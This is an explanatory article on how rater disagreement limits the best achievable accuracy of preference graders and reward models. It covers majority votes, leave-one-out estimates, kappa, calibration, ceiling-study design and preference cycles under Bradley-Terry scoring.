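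Real tests should fall in between, since some pairs are closer than others. The distance C − A is half the average of m(1 − m), and m(1 − m) is largest for pairs with a margin of 0.5 and zero for unanimous or evenly split ones. In the hundred-pair example, the pairs with p = 0.75 account for 5 of the 6.8 points. The distance is at most 12.5 points, which it reaches only when three-quarters of raters favour one output on every pair. Narrowing the range further requires information about individual pairs, and therefore several ratings of each.

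The upper bound comes from a 1967 result about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new item by copying the label of the most similar stored item. With unlimited data, the two items are practically identical, so copying the label amounts to predicting one rater's answer from another's, and the classifier is right with probability A. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that its error rate is at most twice the lowest possible one, or 1 − A ≤ 2(1 − C) in the notation used here. When A = 73%, this would allow a ceiling of up to 86.5%. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, interpreted this bound to mean that the nearest neighbour holds half of the classification information in an infinite sample. Cover and Hart's sharper version, 1 − A ≤ 2C(1 − C), rearranges into the square-root bound. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*,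 proved that this sharper inequality holds for every distribution of the data.

### How a grader can predict a rater better than another rater can

When one rater's answer is used to predict another's, noise in either answer can make the two disagree. A good grader's choice has no noise, so only noise in the rater's answer can cause a mismatch.

On a pair with p = 0.75, two raters agree only 62.5% of the time, because the quarter of raters who hold the minority view match the next rater just 25% of the time. The grader always takes the majority side, so it matches a rater's choice 75% of the time. It can do this without better judgement than the raters, because it only has to learn from many answers on similar pairs which way most raters lean.

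*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulated annotators to show that a classifier can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each item had a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each annotator labelled it positive with a probability given by the logistic function of x. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,000 labels, half from each of two annotators, and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier's average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other.

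The formulas for A and C predict almost exactly this result. Averaging over the normal distribution of x gives E[m] = 0.35 and E[m²] = 0.17, so C = 67.5% and A = 58.7%. F1 should be close to accuracy because positive and negative labels are equally common. The classifier had therefore reached its ceiling, about nine points above the annotators' agreement.

In a second set of simulations, the two annotators had different thresholds for calling an item positive. This widened the classifier's lead, because it learned a threshold between theirs, which was closer to each annotator's than theirs were to each other. The classifier often kept its lead when the annotators were made much more consistent, but could lose it when it wasn't given a second variable that influenced their labels. Similarly, a grader that misses something raters care about can score below A even though its ceiling is above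 A.

The simulations are deliberately simple, and Richie and colleagues concede that the result may seem obvious. But they also cite real cases from an earlier review, which found 20 systems in six papers that outperformed the agreement between their annotators. A grader whose score equals rater agreement may therefore still have room to improve.

### A majority vote raises the ceiling

When several raters judge each pair and the majority vote sets the correct answer, the best grader still picks the output that most of the population prefers, but it is right more often because a majority vote matches that preference more often than a single rater does. For a pair with p = 0.8, three raters all choose the favoured output with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority therefore chooses it 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single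 rater.

With an odd number of raters, the majority-label ceiling for a pair is the probability that more than half of them choose the favoured output. The ceiling for a test is the average of these probabilities over its pairs.

| Pairs | One rater | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95 | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| p = 0.8 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| p = 0.75 | 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
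| p = 0.55 | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hundred-pair example | 78% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

The figure of 83.5% is 0.4 × 99.3% + 0.4 × 84.4% + 0.2 × 50%. Replacing single answers with the majority of three raises the best grader's score by 5.5 points without changing any of its choices. Adding more raters can't raise the ceiling in this example above 90%, because raters are evenly split on 20% of the pairs and the grader can only guess the majority on those. Close pairs also need many raters. At p = 0.55, it would take about 160 for the majority to have a 90% chance of favoring the response that raters are more likely to prefer.

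Averaging the raters also makes automated judges look better when raters give scores instead of choices. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between language-model judges and humans rose from 0.418 to 0.519 when the judges were compared with the mean of three raters instead of one rater at a time, even though the judges' scores were the same. Comparing 0.519 with the correlation between two single raters would therefore favour the judges. To avoid this, the study held out one rater and compared both that rater and the judges with the mean of the other two.

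Several studies use the word "ceiling" for how closely one human's ratings match a group's. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that a single rater's fluency scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of 80 raters. It calls this correlation the human ceiling and puts the theoretical maximum for a model at about 0.99.

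Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to pairwise choices in *TASTE*. Panels of five professional designers compared images from four text-to-image models. A small grader trained on these comparisons reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with the paper's "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%.

One rater's agreement with a panel is a useful human benchmark, but it can be above or below the true ceiling. The best possible grader does at least as well as a rater who isn't on the panel, for the same reason as before. But counting a rater's own vote towards the majority raises that rater's agreement with it. If five raters chose by flipping coins, each would match the panel's majority about 69% of the time, while no grader could expect to match it more than 50% of the time.

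### From matching raters to being right

So far, the ceiling concerns only how well a grader can predict people's answers. Under strict assumptions, the same reasoning also converts measured accuracy into accuracy against the truth. Suppose one output in each pair really is better, and each label has the same chance ε of being wrong, independently of which pairs the grader gets wrong. If the grader picks the better output with probability t, it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

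measured accuracy = t(1 − ε) + (1 − t)ε.

With 20% wrong labels, a grader that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. A perfect grader would score 80%. Solving for t gives the correction,

t = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

which recovers (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 95%.

Label errors also make graders look more alike, because they multiply every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 20%, a five-point difference in true accuracy appears as three points. The correction reverses this shrinkage but magnifies any mistake in ε. If the true error rate were 18%, a measured 77% would correspond to 92.2% accuracy, and if it were 22%, to 98.2%. A developer who knew ε only to within two points would therefore have a six-point range for the grader's true accuracy.

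Estimating the rater error rate ε from the agreement rate A requires the same assumptions. If raters err independently 20% of the time on every pair, two raters agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Every pair then has a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which puts the accuracy ceiling at the top of the range that 68% agreement allows, (1 + √0.36)/2 = 80%. Inferring ε = 20% from A = 68% is therefore valid only if the noise is uniform across pairs.

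Even if raters err independently, graders with the same true accuracy can get different scores when the rate of wrong labels varies between pairs. Suppose half the pairs have no wrong labels and 40% of the labels on the other half are wrong, for an average of 20%. A grader that is right 95% of the time will agree with 79% of the labels if all its errors fall on the noisy half, and with 75% if they all fall on the clean half.

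Shared errors distort these estimates far more than independent errors do. Suppose instead that all raters give the wrong answer on the same 20% of the pairs, as many people do on the bat-and-ball question, and the right answer on the rest. Agreement and the single-label ceiling are now both 100%, although a fifth of the labels are still wrong. A grader that reproduces the raters' mistakes scores 100% but is right only 80% of the time. The correction would put its true accuracy at (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 133%.

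A developer can see that an impossible result like that is wrong, but a plausible result can be just as wrong. A grader that agrees with these labels on 77% of pairs might disagree with them on the 20% of pairs where they are wrong and on another 3% where they are right, so its true accuracy would be 97%. Or it might repeat all the raters' mistakes and make its own on another 23% of pairs, so its true accuracy would be only 57%. The corrected accuracy would be 95% in both cases.

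Even when raters share errors, their average accuracy against the truth can't exceed C. A grader that always picked the truly better output would match single answers at a rate equal to the raters' average accuracy, and no grader can exceed C. When raters agree 73% of the time, they can therefore be right at most 83.9% of the time on average. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a looser bound, the square root of average agreement, which would be about 85.4% here. That bound also covers questions with more than two possible answers, but it assumes that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. Both results give only an upper limit on the raters' accuracy.

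### The ceiling belongs to the test

C is an average over pairs, so it depends on which pairs are chosen. If a developer adds 100 pairs with p = 0.55 to the hundred-pair example, the ceiling falls from 78% to (78 + 55)/2 = 66.5%. An unchanged grader that always picks the majority side would lose 11.5 points of accuracy. The same could happen gradually if a developer draws test pairs from language models that are becoming more evenly matched.

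Removing close pairs raises the ceiling. Without the 20 even pairs, it would be 68/80 = 85%. In practice, nobody knows which pairs are even, so a developer might collect two raters' answers per pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. About 71 of the 100 pairs would remain, and the best grader would match 63.6 of them on average, for a ceiling of 89.3%. About ten of the 20 even pairs would still be included because their two raters happened to make the same choice, and the answers would not distinguish them from the other remaining pairs.

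Comparing raw accuracy across tests can therefore be misleading. A grader that scores 80% on the filtered test is about nine points below that test's ceiling, while one that scores 74% on the original test is only four points below its ceiling.

A grader can score slightly above C by chance. Because the raters' answers vary randomly, the best grader's score on the hundred-pair test has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so 82% would be unremarkable. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.38 points, and 82% would need an explanation. Ishida and colleagues suggest overfitting to the test set as one possibility. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly argues that classifiers that outperform a reasonable model of a human may be learning the noise in a dataset. It concludes that a common dataset for detecting controversy was exhausted,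 and that telling better methods apart would take more data.

Another explanation is that the ceiling came from different raters, or from raters working under different conditions. Ushio and colleagues describe such a case in image recognition. The makers of the CIFAR-10 dataset had its photographs labelled before shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, around 50 people labelled each of the shrunken test images, and they were less certain. The minimum error rate calculated from their answers was higher than the error rate a model had already achieved on the original labels, because the calculated minimum applied to a harder labelling task. Similarly, a ceiling measured with hurried crowdworkers could be too low for a test that careful experts had labelled.

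The ceiling also depends on what information the grader receives. In the basic case, p is the preference probability across all raters. If the grader also knows which group a rater belongs to, it can use that group's probability instead. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first output with probability 0.95 and the other 40% prefer it with probability 0.25. The overall p is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.67, so a grader that doesn't know the group can be right at most 67% of the time. A grader that knows the group can pick the first output for the first group and the second output for the other, and be right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87% of the time.

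Extra information never lowers the ceiling, but raises it only if the information sometimes changes the best choice. If half the raters preferred the first output with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.55, the grader would pick that output for everyone, and the ceiling would be 75% with or without group information. Standard training discards group information. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure as fitting a single score to the pooled answers of annotators who each have their own preferences. Using a single score per output can also lower a grader's best possible accuracy below C, because no set of scores can reproduce a preference cycle.

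## Estimating the ceiling from repeated ratings

The ceiling C is an average over preference probabilities that nobody observes, so a developer has to estimate it for a particular test from ratings, usually only a few per pair.

If the probabilities were known, estimating the unavoidable error, 1 − C, would be easy. Ishida and colleagues average the smaller of p and 1 − p across the pairs, which gives 22% in the hundred-pair example. For n randomly drawn pairs, they prove that the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ) / 8n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%, this margin is 2.1 percentage points.

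Raters sometimes give something close to a probability. Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into probabilities of acceptance, and estimated an unavoidable error of 6.8% to 9.6% in predicting each year's decisions from 2017 to 2023. Raters who compare two outputs usually give only a choice, so the obvious substitute for p is the share who chose the first output.

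### Why vote shares overstate the ceiling

When three people rate an evenly split pair, the vote is either 3–0 or 2–1, so the majority's share is at least two-thirds even though the true probability is one-half. It averages 75%, because a quarter of such votes are unanimous (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3). The same calculation gives 81.25% for the pairs with p = 0.75 and 95.25% for those with p = 0.95. Over the hundred pairs, the average majority share is 0.4 × 95.25% + 0.4 × 81.25% + 0.2 × 75% = 85.6%, well above the ceiling of 78%.

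The ceiling estimated from vote shares is too high on average, or at best correct. Let p be the probability that a rater chooses the first output, and let u be the share of sampled raters who choose it, so that u equals p on average. The smaller of u and 1 − u is never more than u, so its average is at most p. It is also never more than 1 − u, so its average is at most 1 − p. The estimated error is therefore, on average, no higher than the true minimum error, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Ishida and colleagues prove that the vote-share estimate is generally biased, and Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimated error is never too high on average.

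Asking more raters about each pair reduces this bias, but rating more pairs doesn't remove it. Ushio and colleagues show that with k raters, the bias on a pair with margin m is at most p(1 − p)/(km), and never more than √(π/2k). As raters are added, it therefore shrinks faster on lopsided pairs than on close ones. With 50 raters per pair, the average majority share in the hundred-pair example would still be too high, at 79.1%, and almost all of the remaining bias would come from the 20 even pairs.

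For a two-category version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 50 labels per image, Ushio and colleagues proved that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier bound was 55.7 points. The new result depends on nearly all of the photographs being easy to classify, so it gives little reason to expect a similarly small bias for preference data, where many pairs are close.

### Leaving one rater out

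The bias would disappear if the developer knew which output most of the population prefers. Ishida and colleagues show that averaging the share of votes for the other output would then give an unbiased estimate of the error. The developer doesn't know the population's preference, but can guess it from the raters. To compute the leave-one-out estimate, the developer sets one rater aside, predicts that rater's answer from the majority of the others, and repeats this for every rater.

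If the other raters' majority vote picks the population's favourite with probability s, it matches the held-out rater with probability max(p, 1 − p) − (1 − s)m. The estimate is therefore too low on average whenever that vote can be wrong about a pair that isn't evenly split. With three raters, the other two either agree or tie. Breaking ties at random is equivalent to copying one of them, so the estimate equals the agreement rate A, which is 71.2% in the example. With four raters, the majority of the other three is more reliable, and the estimate rises to 74.6%.

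| Raters per pair | Leave-one-out estimate | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 71.2% | 85.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 80.7% |
| 50 | 78.0% | 79.1% |

The true ceiling of 78% lies between the two estimates in every row. The table shows long-run averages, so in a small study either estimate could fall on the wrong side of C by chance.

Neuroscientists use a similar method to put upper and lower bounds on the best score a model of brain activity could achieve, which they call the noise ceiling. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* first correlates each person's brain data with the group average, which slightly overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own data. It then removes the person from the average to get a lower bound. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning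 recruits a frontoparietal control network* reports only the lower bound, as a conservative benchmark. The share of raters who agree with their group's majority is also too high an estimate, because each rater's own vote helps determine the majority.

### What a third and a fourth rater reveal

The agreement rate alone already limits the example's ceiling to between 71.2% and 82.6%, and a third rater cannot narrow that range. Three raters form three pairs of raters. If all three choose the same output, all three pairs agree. If they split 2–1, exactly one pair agrees. Writing U for the share of unanimous votes,

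A = U + (1 − U)/3, so U = (3A − 1)/2.

In any dataset with two options and three raters per item, average pairwise agreement determines how often all three raters agree, because every item is either unanimous or split two to one. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports both figures for a two-way label in five languages. For Norwegian, average pairwise agreement was 77%, which implies unanimity of 65.5%, and the reported figure was 65%. The other four languages also match to within rounding.

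A third rater makes the estimate of A more precise. With 1,000 pairs like those in the example, the standard error falls from 1.4 points to 1.0.

The limit comes from a general result about repeated yes-or-no answers. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that t answers per item are enough to estimate the first t moments of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to the power t. According to *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021), the answers determine nothing beyond those moments, however many items there are. A third answer would therefore normally add the third moment. But in a preference test the order of the two outputs is arbitrary, and swapping them turns p into 1 − p. The third moment depends on that order, so it carries no information about the margins.

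A fourth rater does add something. Count a vote for the first output as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, so that a vote is worth 2p − 1 on average. The product of four independent votes then averages (2p − 1)⁴ = m⁴. The product is −1 if the raters split 3–1 and +1 if they split 4–0 or 2–2. If T is the share of pairs that split 3–1, this gives

E[m⁴] = 1 − 2T.

In the example, 35.63% of pairs would split 3–1, so E[m⁴] = 0.287.

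Hölder's inequality turns this into a better lower bound. Writing m² as m^(2/3) × m^(4/3), it states that E[m²] ≤ E[m]^(2/3) × E[m⁴]^(1/3). Rearranging gives

E[m] ≥ E[m²]^(3/2) / E[m⁴]^(1/2) = 0.276/0.536 = 0.515.

The ceiling is therefore at least (1 + 0.515)/2 = 75.7%, up from 71.2%.

The same two averages also lower the upper bound. For every m between 0 and 1,

m ≤ (2 + 11m² − 4m⁴)/9,

because the right side minus the left equals (1 − m)(2m − 1)²(2 + m)/9, which is never negative. Averaging over the example's pairs gives E[m] ≤ 0.613 and a ceiling of at most 80.6%. One additional rater has narrowed the range from 11.4 points to 4.9.

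With four raters per pair, a study can also test whether all pairs are equally difficult. If every pair had the same margin, E[m⁴] would equal the square of E[m²], or 0.180 in the example, and 41.0% of pairs would split 3–1, but the actual figure is 35.6%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the study would probably detect the difference. With three raters and two options, a model that assumes equal difficulty fits the unanimity rate perfectly even if difficulty varies.

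### TripScore's correction for noise

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) relied on the assumption of equal difficulty in *TripScore*. They asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. Each expert could choose route A, route B or neither, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time on average.

Their correction assumes that every pair has a correct answer, that every expert gives it with the same probability r, and that wrong answers are divided evenly between the other two options. Two experts then agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

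A = r² + (1 − r)²/2.

Solving for r with A = 0.7169 gives 83.9%, which Qu and colleagues call the human reliability ceiling. Their automated evaluator matched the experts' choices 60.29% of the time. They used the same reasoning to convert this to 68.9% agreement with the correct answers, which is 82.1% of the human ceiling.

As a check, they calculated how often all three experts should agree. They report a prediction of 59.4%, though their formula gives 59.2%, and the observed rate was 59.0%. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that predicts few three-way splits would pass. With three options, the rate of unanimity is U = (3A − 1 + D)/2, where A is the rate at which two experts agree and D is the share of pairs on which all three experts gave different answers. The observed A therefore fixes U at 57.5% plus half of D, and D was only 2.9%.

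The data fit just as well if the pairs differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the experts all agree on 47.8% of the pairs, choose at random between two of the options on 39.0%, and choose at random among all three on 13.2%. Two experts would then agree 71.7% of the time and three would agree 59.0%, as observed. But the best possible grader would match a single expert on only 47.8% + 19.5% + 4.4% = 71.7% of pairs. The published agreement figures are equally consistent with ceilings of 71.7% and 83.9%.

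The correction also treats 60.29% as agreement with a single expert, but Qu and colleagues measured agreement with the majority of three experts. Under their noise model, the majority answer would be correct about 96% of the time. Using that figure lowers the evaluator's estimated agreement with the correct answers from 68.9% to about 62%.

### What kappa corrects for

Many studies report rater agreement as Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa instead of a percentage. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula

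κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the raters use each answer overall. If 90% of all answers are "yes", two people who ignored the question entirely but kept to that rate would agree 82% of the time, and kappa discounts this.

In a preference test that shows the outputs in random order, each side wins about half the time, so Aₑ = 0.5 and κ = 2A − 1. Here κ equals E[m²], which is 0.424 in the hundred-pair example. Kappa is then the agreement rate on a different scale, so comparing it directly with a grader's accuracy makes no sense.

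When the order of the two options isn't random, kappa can change even if raters' preferences don't. For the Danish labels in *Gold vs. Translation*, average pairwise agreement was 89% but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, which implies that one of the two labels made up about 92% of the answers. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.88.

In a hypothetical preference study, raters agree 89% of the time, and a new model's output always appears first and wins 92% of the votes. Shuffling the order of the outputs would raise kappa from 0.25 to 0.78, even if every rater still preferred the same texts. A grader that reads both texts would have the same ceiling either way, somewhere between 89% and 94.2%. Kappa can help show whether raters distinguish between items at all, but a developer needs the underlying agreement rate to estimate the ceiling.

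### Using probabilities from another source

Sometimes a developer has many ratings from the wrong people, such as hurried crowdworkers, and only one answer per pair from the raters who matter. Ushio and colleagues developed a method for this situation. They sort the pairs by the rough probabilities from the first group, then use isotonic calibration, which finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the second group's answers by squared error. They then apply the direct estimator to the fitted probabilities.

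The estimate provably converges to the truth if the rough probabilities rank the items correctly, however distorted their values are. Convergence may be slow, since the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many. Random noise in the rough probabilities adds an error that more items don't remove. If those probabilities are vote shares from three raters, the noise can have a standard deviation of up to 0.29, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. In the noisy case, the proof also requires that the distortion never shrink real differences too much, although the method still performed well in simulations that broke this condition.

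On the CIFAR-10 photographs, all the calibration methods gave much more plausible estimates than the uncalibrated labels from the shrunken images. The researchers used FeeBee, a benchmark that adds known amounts of label noise and checks whether an estimate rises by the right amount, to compare methods without knowing the true minimum. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, were among the best methods on most of the six datasets. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, isotonic calibration had an error score of 0.003, compared with 0.014 for beta calibration, a more flexible parametric method.

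Ushio and colleagues also warn that calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the ceiling. If two categories are equally common and perfectly separable, a method that gives every item a 50% probability of belonging to each is calibrated, but it puts the ceiling at 50% when the true ceiling is 100%.

A grader's own probabilities can also understate the ceiling. A calibrated grader's average confidence equals its accuracy, which can't exceed C, so it is a lower bound on the ceiling. A grader that recognised the 40 clearest pairs in the example but could only guess on the other 60 would report 95% confidence on the first group and 50% on the second. Its average confidence would be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%, ten points below the ceiling.

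This bound is useful on new pairs of the same kind, where the developer can calculate it without collecting ratings. On pairs that raters have already judged, measured accuracy already gives the same bound. The bound fails if the grader is overconfident. When Ishida and colleagues put the probabilities from neural networks trained on single labels into the direct estimator, the estimated minimum error was usually too low. Networks trained on probabilities instead of single labels didn't have this problem.

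### Designing a ceiling study

A developer can estimate the ceiling by drawing about 1,000 pairs at random from the test set and collecting four independent ratings for each. Learning anything about the spread of the margins takes at least four ratings per pair. A fifth would add precision but would not allow the developer to estimate another moment of the margin distribution. That would take six ratings per pair, and the money might be better spent on rating more pairs.

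For each pair, four raters should be newly drawn at random from the same pool that labels the rest of the test. If the same four people judge every pair, the results may not apply to other raters. Raters should work separately, and the order of the two outputs should be random so that a habit of choosing the left-hand text isn't mistaken for a preference.

Researchers should decide how to handle ties before the study begins. Dropping pairs that a rater calls a tie removes mostly close pairs, which raises the ceiling. A simple solution is to require every rater to choose and to ask separately how strong the preference is. If the main test allows ties, the ceiling study has to allow them and handle them the same way.

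Showing some raters the same pair again after a few weeks is also worthwhile, but a rater's second answer can't replace a rating from someone else. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* found that annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another in every dataset except one, which contained many low-quality annotations. Counting repeats as independent ratings would therefore usually inflate A and the estimated ceiling.

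Repeated ratings give a range for the accuracy ceiling of a grader that knows who is rating. If raters repeat their own answer with probability R and don't remember their earlier answers, that ceiling is between R and (1 + √(2R − 1))/2. The 68.0% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would put it between 68% and 80%.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling pairs, keeping all the ratings of each pair together. *Gold vs. Translation* did this 5,000 times for each language and got an interval of 71% to 83% around the Norwegian agreement rate of 77%. For 1,000 pairs like those in the hundred-pair example, the 95% interval would be about ±2.8 points around the lower bound of 75.7% and ±1.8 points around the upper bound of 80.6%. A cautious developer would report a ceiling between 73% and 82%. With 4,000 pairs, the range would narrow only to 74% to 82%, so most of the remaining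 uncertainty would come from having only four raters per pair.

If a small number of raters supply most of the answers, resampling pairs understates how much the result could change with different raters. Resampling raters and pairs together overstates the variation. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method counts the measurement noise three times. The paper's correction resamples raters alone, pairs alone and both together, then subtracts the third variance from twice the sum of the first two.

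## Preference cycles and what a single score loses

The ceiling C assumes that a grader can choose freely on every pair. Most graders can't, because they give each reply one score and prefer the one with the higher score. If reply X scores above reply Y and Y scores above reply Z, then X must also score above Z. But raters' majorities can form a cycle, with most raters preferring X to Y, most preferring Y to Z, and most preferring Z to X. A grader with single scores then has to go against the majority on at least one of these pairs, so the best accuracy it can reach, the single-score ceiling, is below C.

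Preferences can seem to conflict with a single score in three ways, but only a true cycle lowers the highest accuracy a single-score grader can reach. In a true cycle, most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In other cases, the majority preferences form a consistent order, but the score gaps between pairs don't add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. A small sample of votes can also show a cycle by chance when the population has none.

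### A cycle among consistent raters

Suppose raters judge three replies to a request for a recipe. A third of the raters care most about brevity and rank the replies A, B, C. Another third care most about accuracy and rank them B, C, A. The rest care most about tone and rank them C, A, B. The brevity and tone groups both prefer A to B, so p = 2/3 on that pair. Two-thirds of raters also prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

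A grader that takes both replies as input can follow the majority on every pair and match a randomly drawn rater 66.7% of the time. A grader that scores each reply separately has to rank them. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on two pairs and disagrees on the third, so it matches a rater (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 55.6% of the time. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B do equally well. The other three orders agree with the majority on only one pair each and reach 44.4%.

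Bradley-Terry training doesn't find the best order. Each reply wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the grader predicts 50% for every pair. In practice, random variation in training would break the tie, and the resulting order would match raters half the time on average.

A different formula for turning scores into probabilities wouldn't help. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the output most raters prefer gets the higher score. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also show that checking for cycles of three is enough, because the outputs in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves. For example,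 suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If most also prefer C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle; otherwise, A, C and D do.

### The cost of putting outputs in order

On a pair with margin m, a grader that follows the majority matches a rater with probability (1 + m)/2, and one that goes against it matches with probability (1 − m)/2. Each reversed majority therefore costs m. The best order reverses whichever set of majorities removes all the cycles at the smallest total margin. If a test contains N pairs,

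single-score ceiling = C − (smallest total margin reversed) / N.

In the recipe example, every margin is 1/3 and one reversal breaks the cycle, so the loss is (1/3)/3, or 11.1 percentage points. With only three outputs, reversing the closest pair always loses the least accuracy. If the preferences around a cycle are 75%, 65% and 55%, the margins are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. C is 65%, and the single-score ceiling is 3.3 points lower, at 61.7%.

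The recipe example is the worst case for three outputs if every rater has a consistent ranking. Such a rater can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three preference probabilities add up to at most 2. The smallest is therefore at most 2/3, and its margin is at most 1/3.

With more outputs, reversing one preference can break several cycles at once, and it gets harder to find the smallest set of reversals that removes every cycle. Four outputs can be ranked in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

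A cycle doesn't always affect the choice of the best response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. If the grader reverses one of the 51% majorities, its accuracy over the six pairs falls by 0.02/6, or about 0.3 percentage points. That error doesn't affect a developer who keeps only the best response, as long as the grader ranks the fourth one first.

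A test with one pair per prompt can't detect preference cycles. The grader can rank the two outputs either way without affecting any other pair for that prompt, so the single-score ceiling equals C. The restriction to a single score starts to matter when a developer uses the grader to choose among many outputs. Sixteen outputs for one prompt form 120 pairs, and accuracy on isolated pairs doesn't show whether the raters' majority preferences across those 120 pairs fit a single ranking.

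### Cycles that come from noise

Three outputs can have a clear order, A then B then C, with 70% of raters preferring the higher one in each pair. If a different rater judges each pair, the votes form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7%, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 6.3%. So 21% of such triples show a cycle, although the population's majority preferences have none.

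If the raters guessed, their votes would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of votes are cycles. In the recipe example, where the cycle is real, single votes would form a cycle only 33% of the time (8/27 + 1/27). A raw cycle rate from single votes is therefore weak evidence of whether true cycles exist.

Adding more votes per pair reduces the noise slowly. In the 70% example, the rate of sampled cycles falls to 13.6% when the majority of five raters decides each pair, to about 5% with fifteen raters, and to 1.7% with twenty-five.

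Confirming a particular cycle also takes many answers. With 32 raters on a pair, a two-thirds majority is two standard errors above an even split, so checking one triple takes 96 answers. If the majorities are only 55%, the same standard takes 396 raters per pair. These weak cycles also matter less, since they lower a single-score grader's accuracy on the three pairs by at most 3.3 percentage points.

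Pooling single votes over many triples can at least test the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if raters tend to prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of those preferences, and the expected rate of sampled cycles can't exceed 25%. A rate reliably above 25% would rule the model out, but it wouldn't prove that true cycles exist. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and only 51% prefer A to C, the majority preferences form a consistent order, yet 28.6% of sampled triples would be cycles.

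These calculations assume a different rater for each pair. In the recipe example, if each person made all three comparisons, no individual's answers would form a cycle. The cycle appears only in the pooled answers.

### Ordered preferences whose gaps don't add up

The three outputs with p = 0.7 on every pair also violate Bradley-Terry. A 70% preference corresponds to a log-odds gap of 0.85. Two such gaps add up to 1.69, which implies that 84% of raters prefer A to C, but only 70% do. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C. Although these probabilities are wrong, the scores still rank the outputs correctly, so a grader using them reaches the 70% ceiling. Random mistakes by raters can produce the same pattern.

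In other cases, the order is also wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players whom Elo can rank incorrectly even though the majority results form a consistent order. The first player narrowly beats both of the others, and the second easily beats the third.

Something similar could happen with replies to a question. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a joke to each of two serious replies, and 90% prefer the good serious reply to the poor one. The majority preference in each pair puts the joke first, the good reply second and the poor reply third. However, Tang and colleagues prove that when all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry ranks items by the share of comparisons they win. The joke wins 55% of its comparisons and the good reply wins (45% + 90%)/2 = 67.5%, so Bradley-Terry ranks the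 good reply first.

That order matches a rater 63.3% of the time, while the majority order would match 66.7%. The gap arises because minimising the training loss produces the first order, not because single scores can't represent the majority one. A developer may even prefer the first order, because the good reply disappoints fewer raters overall.

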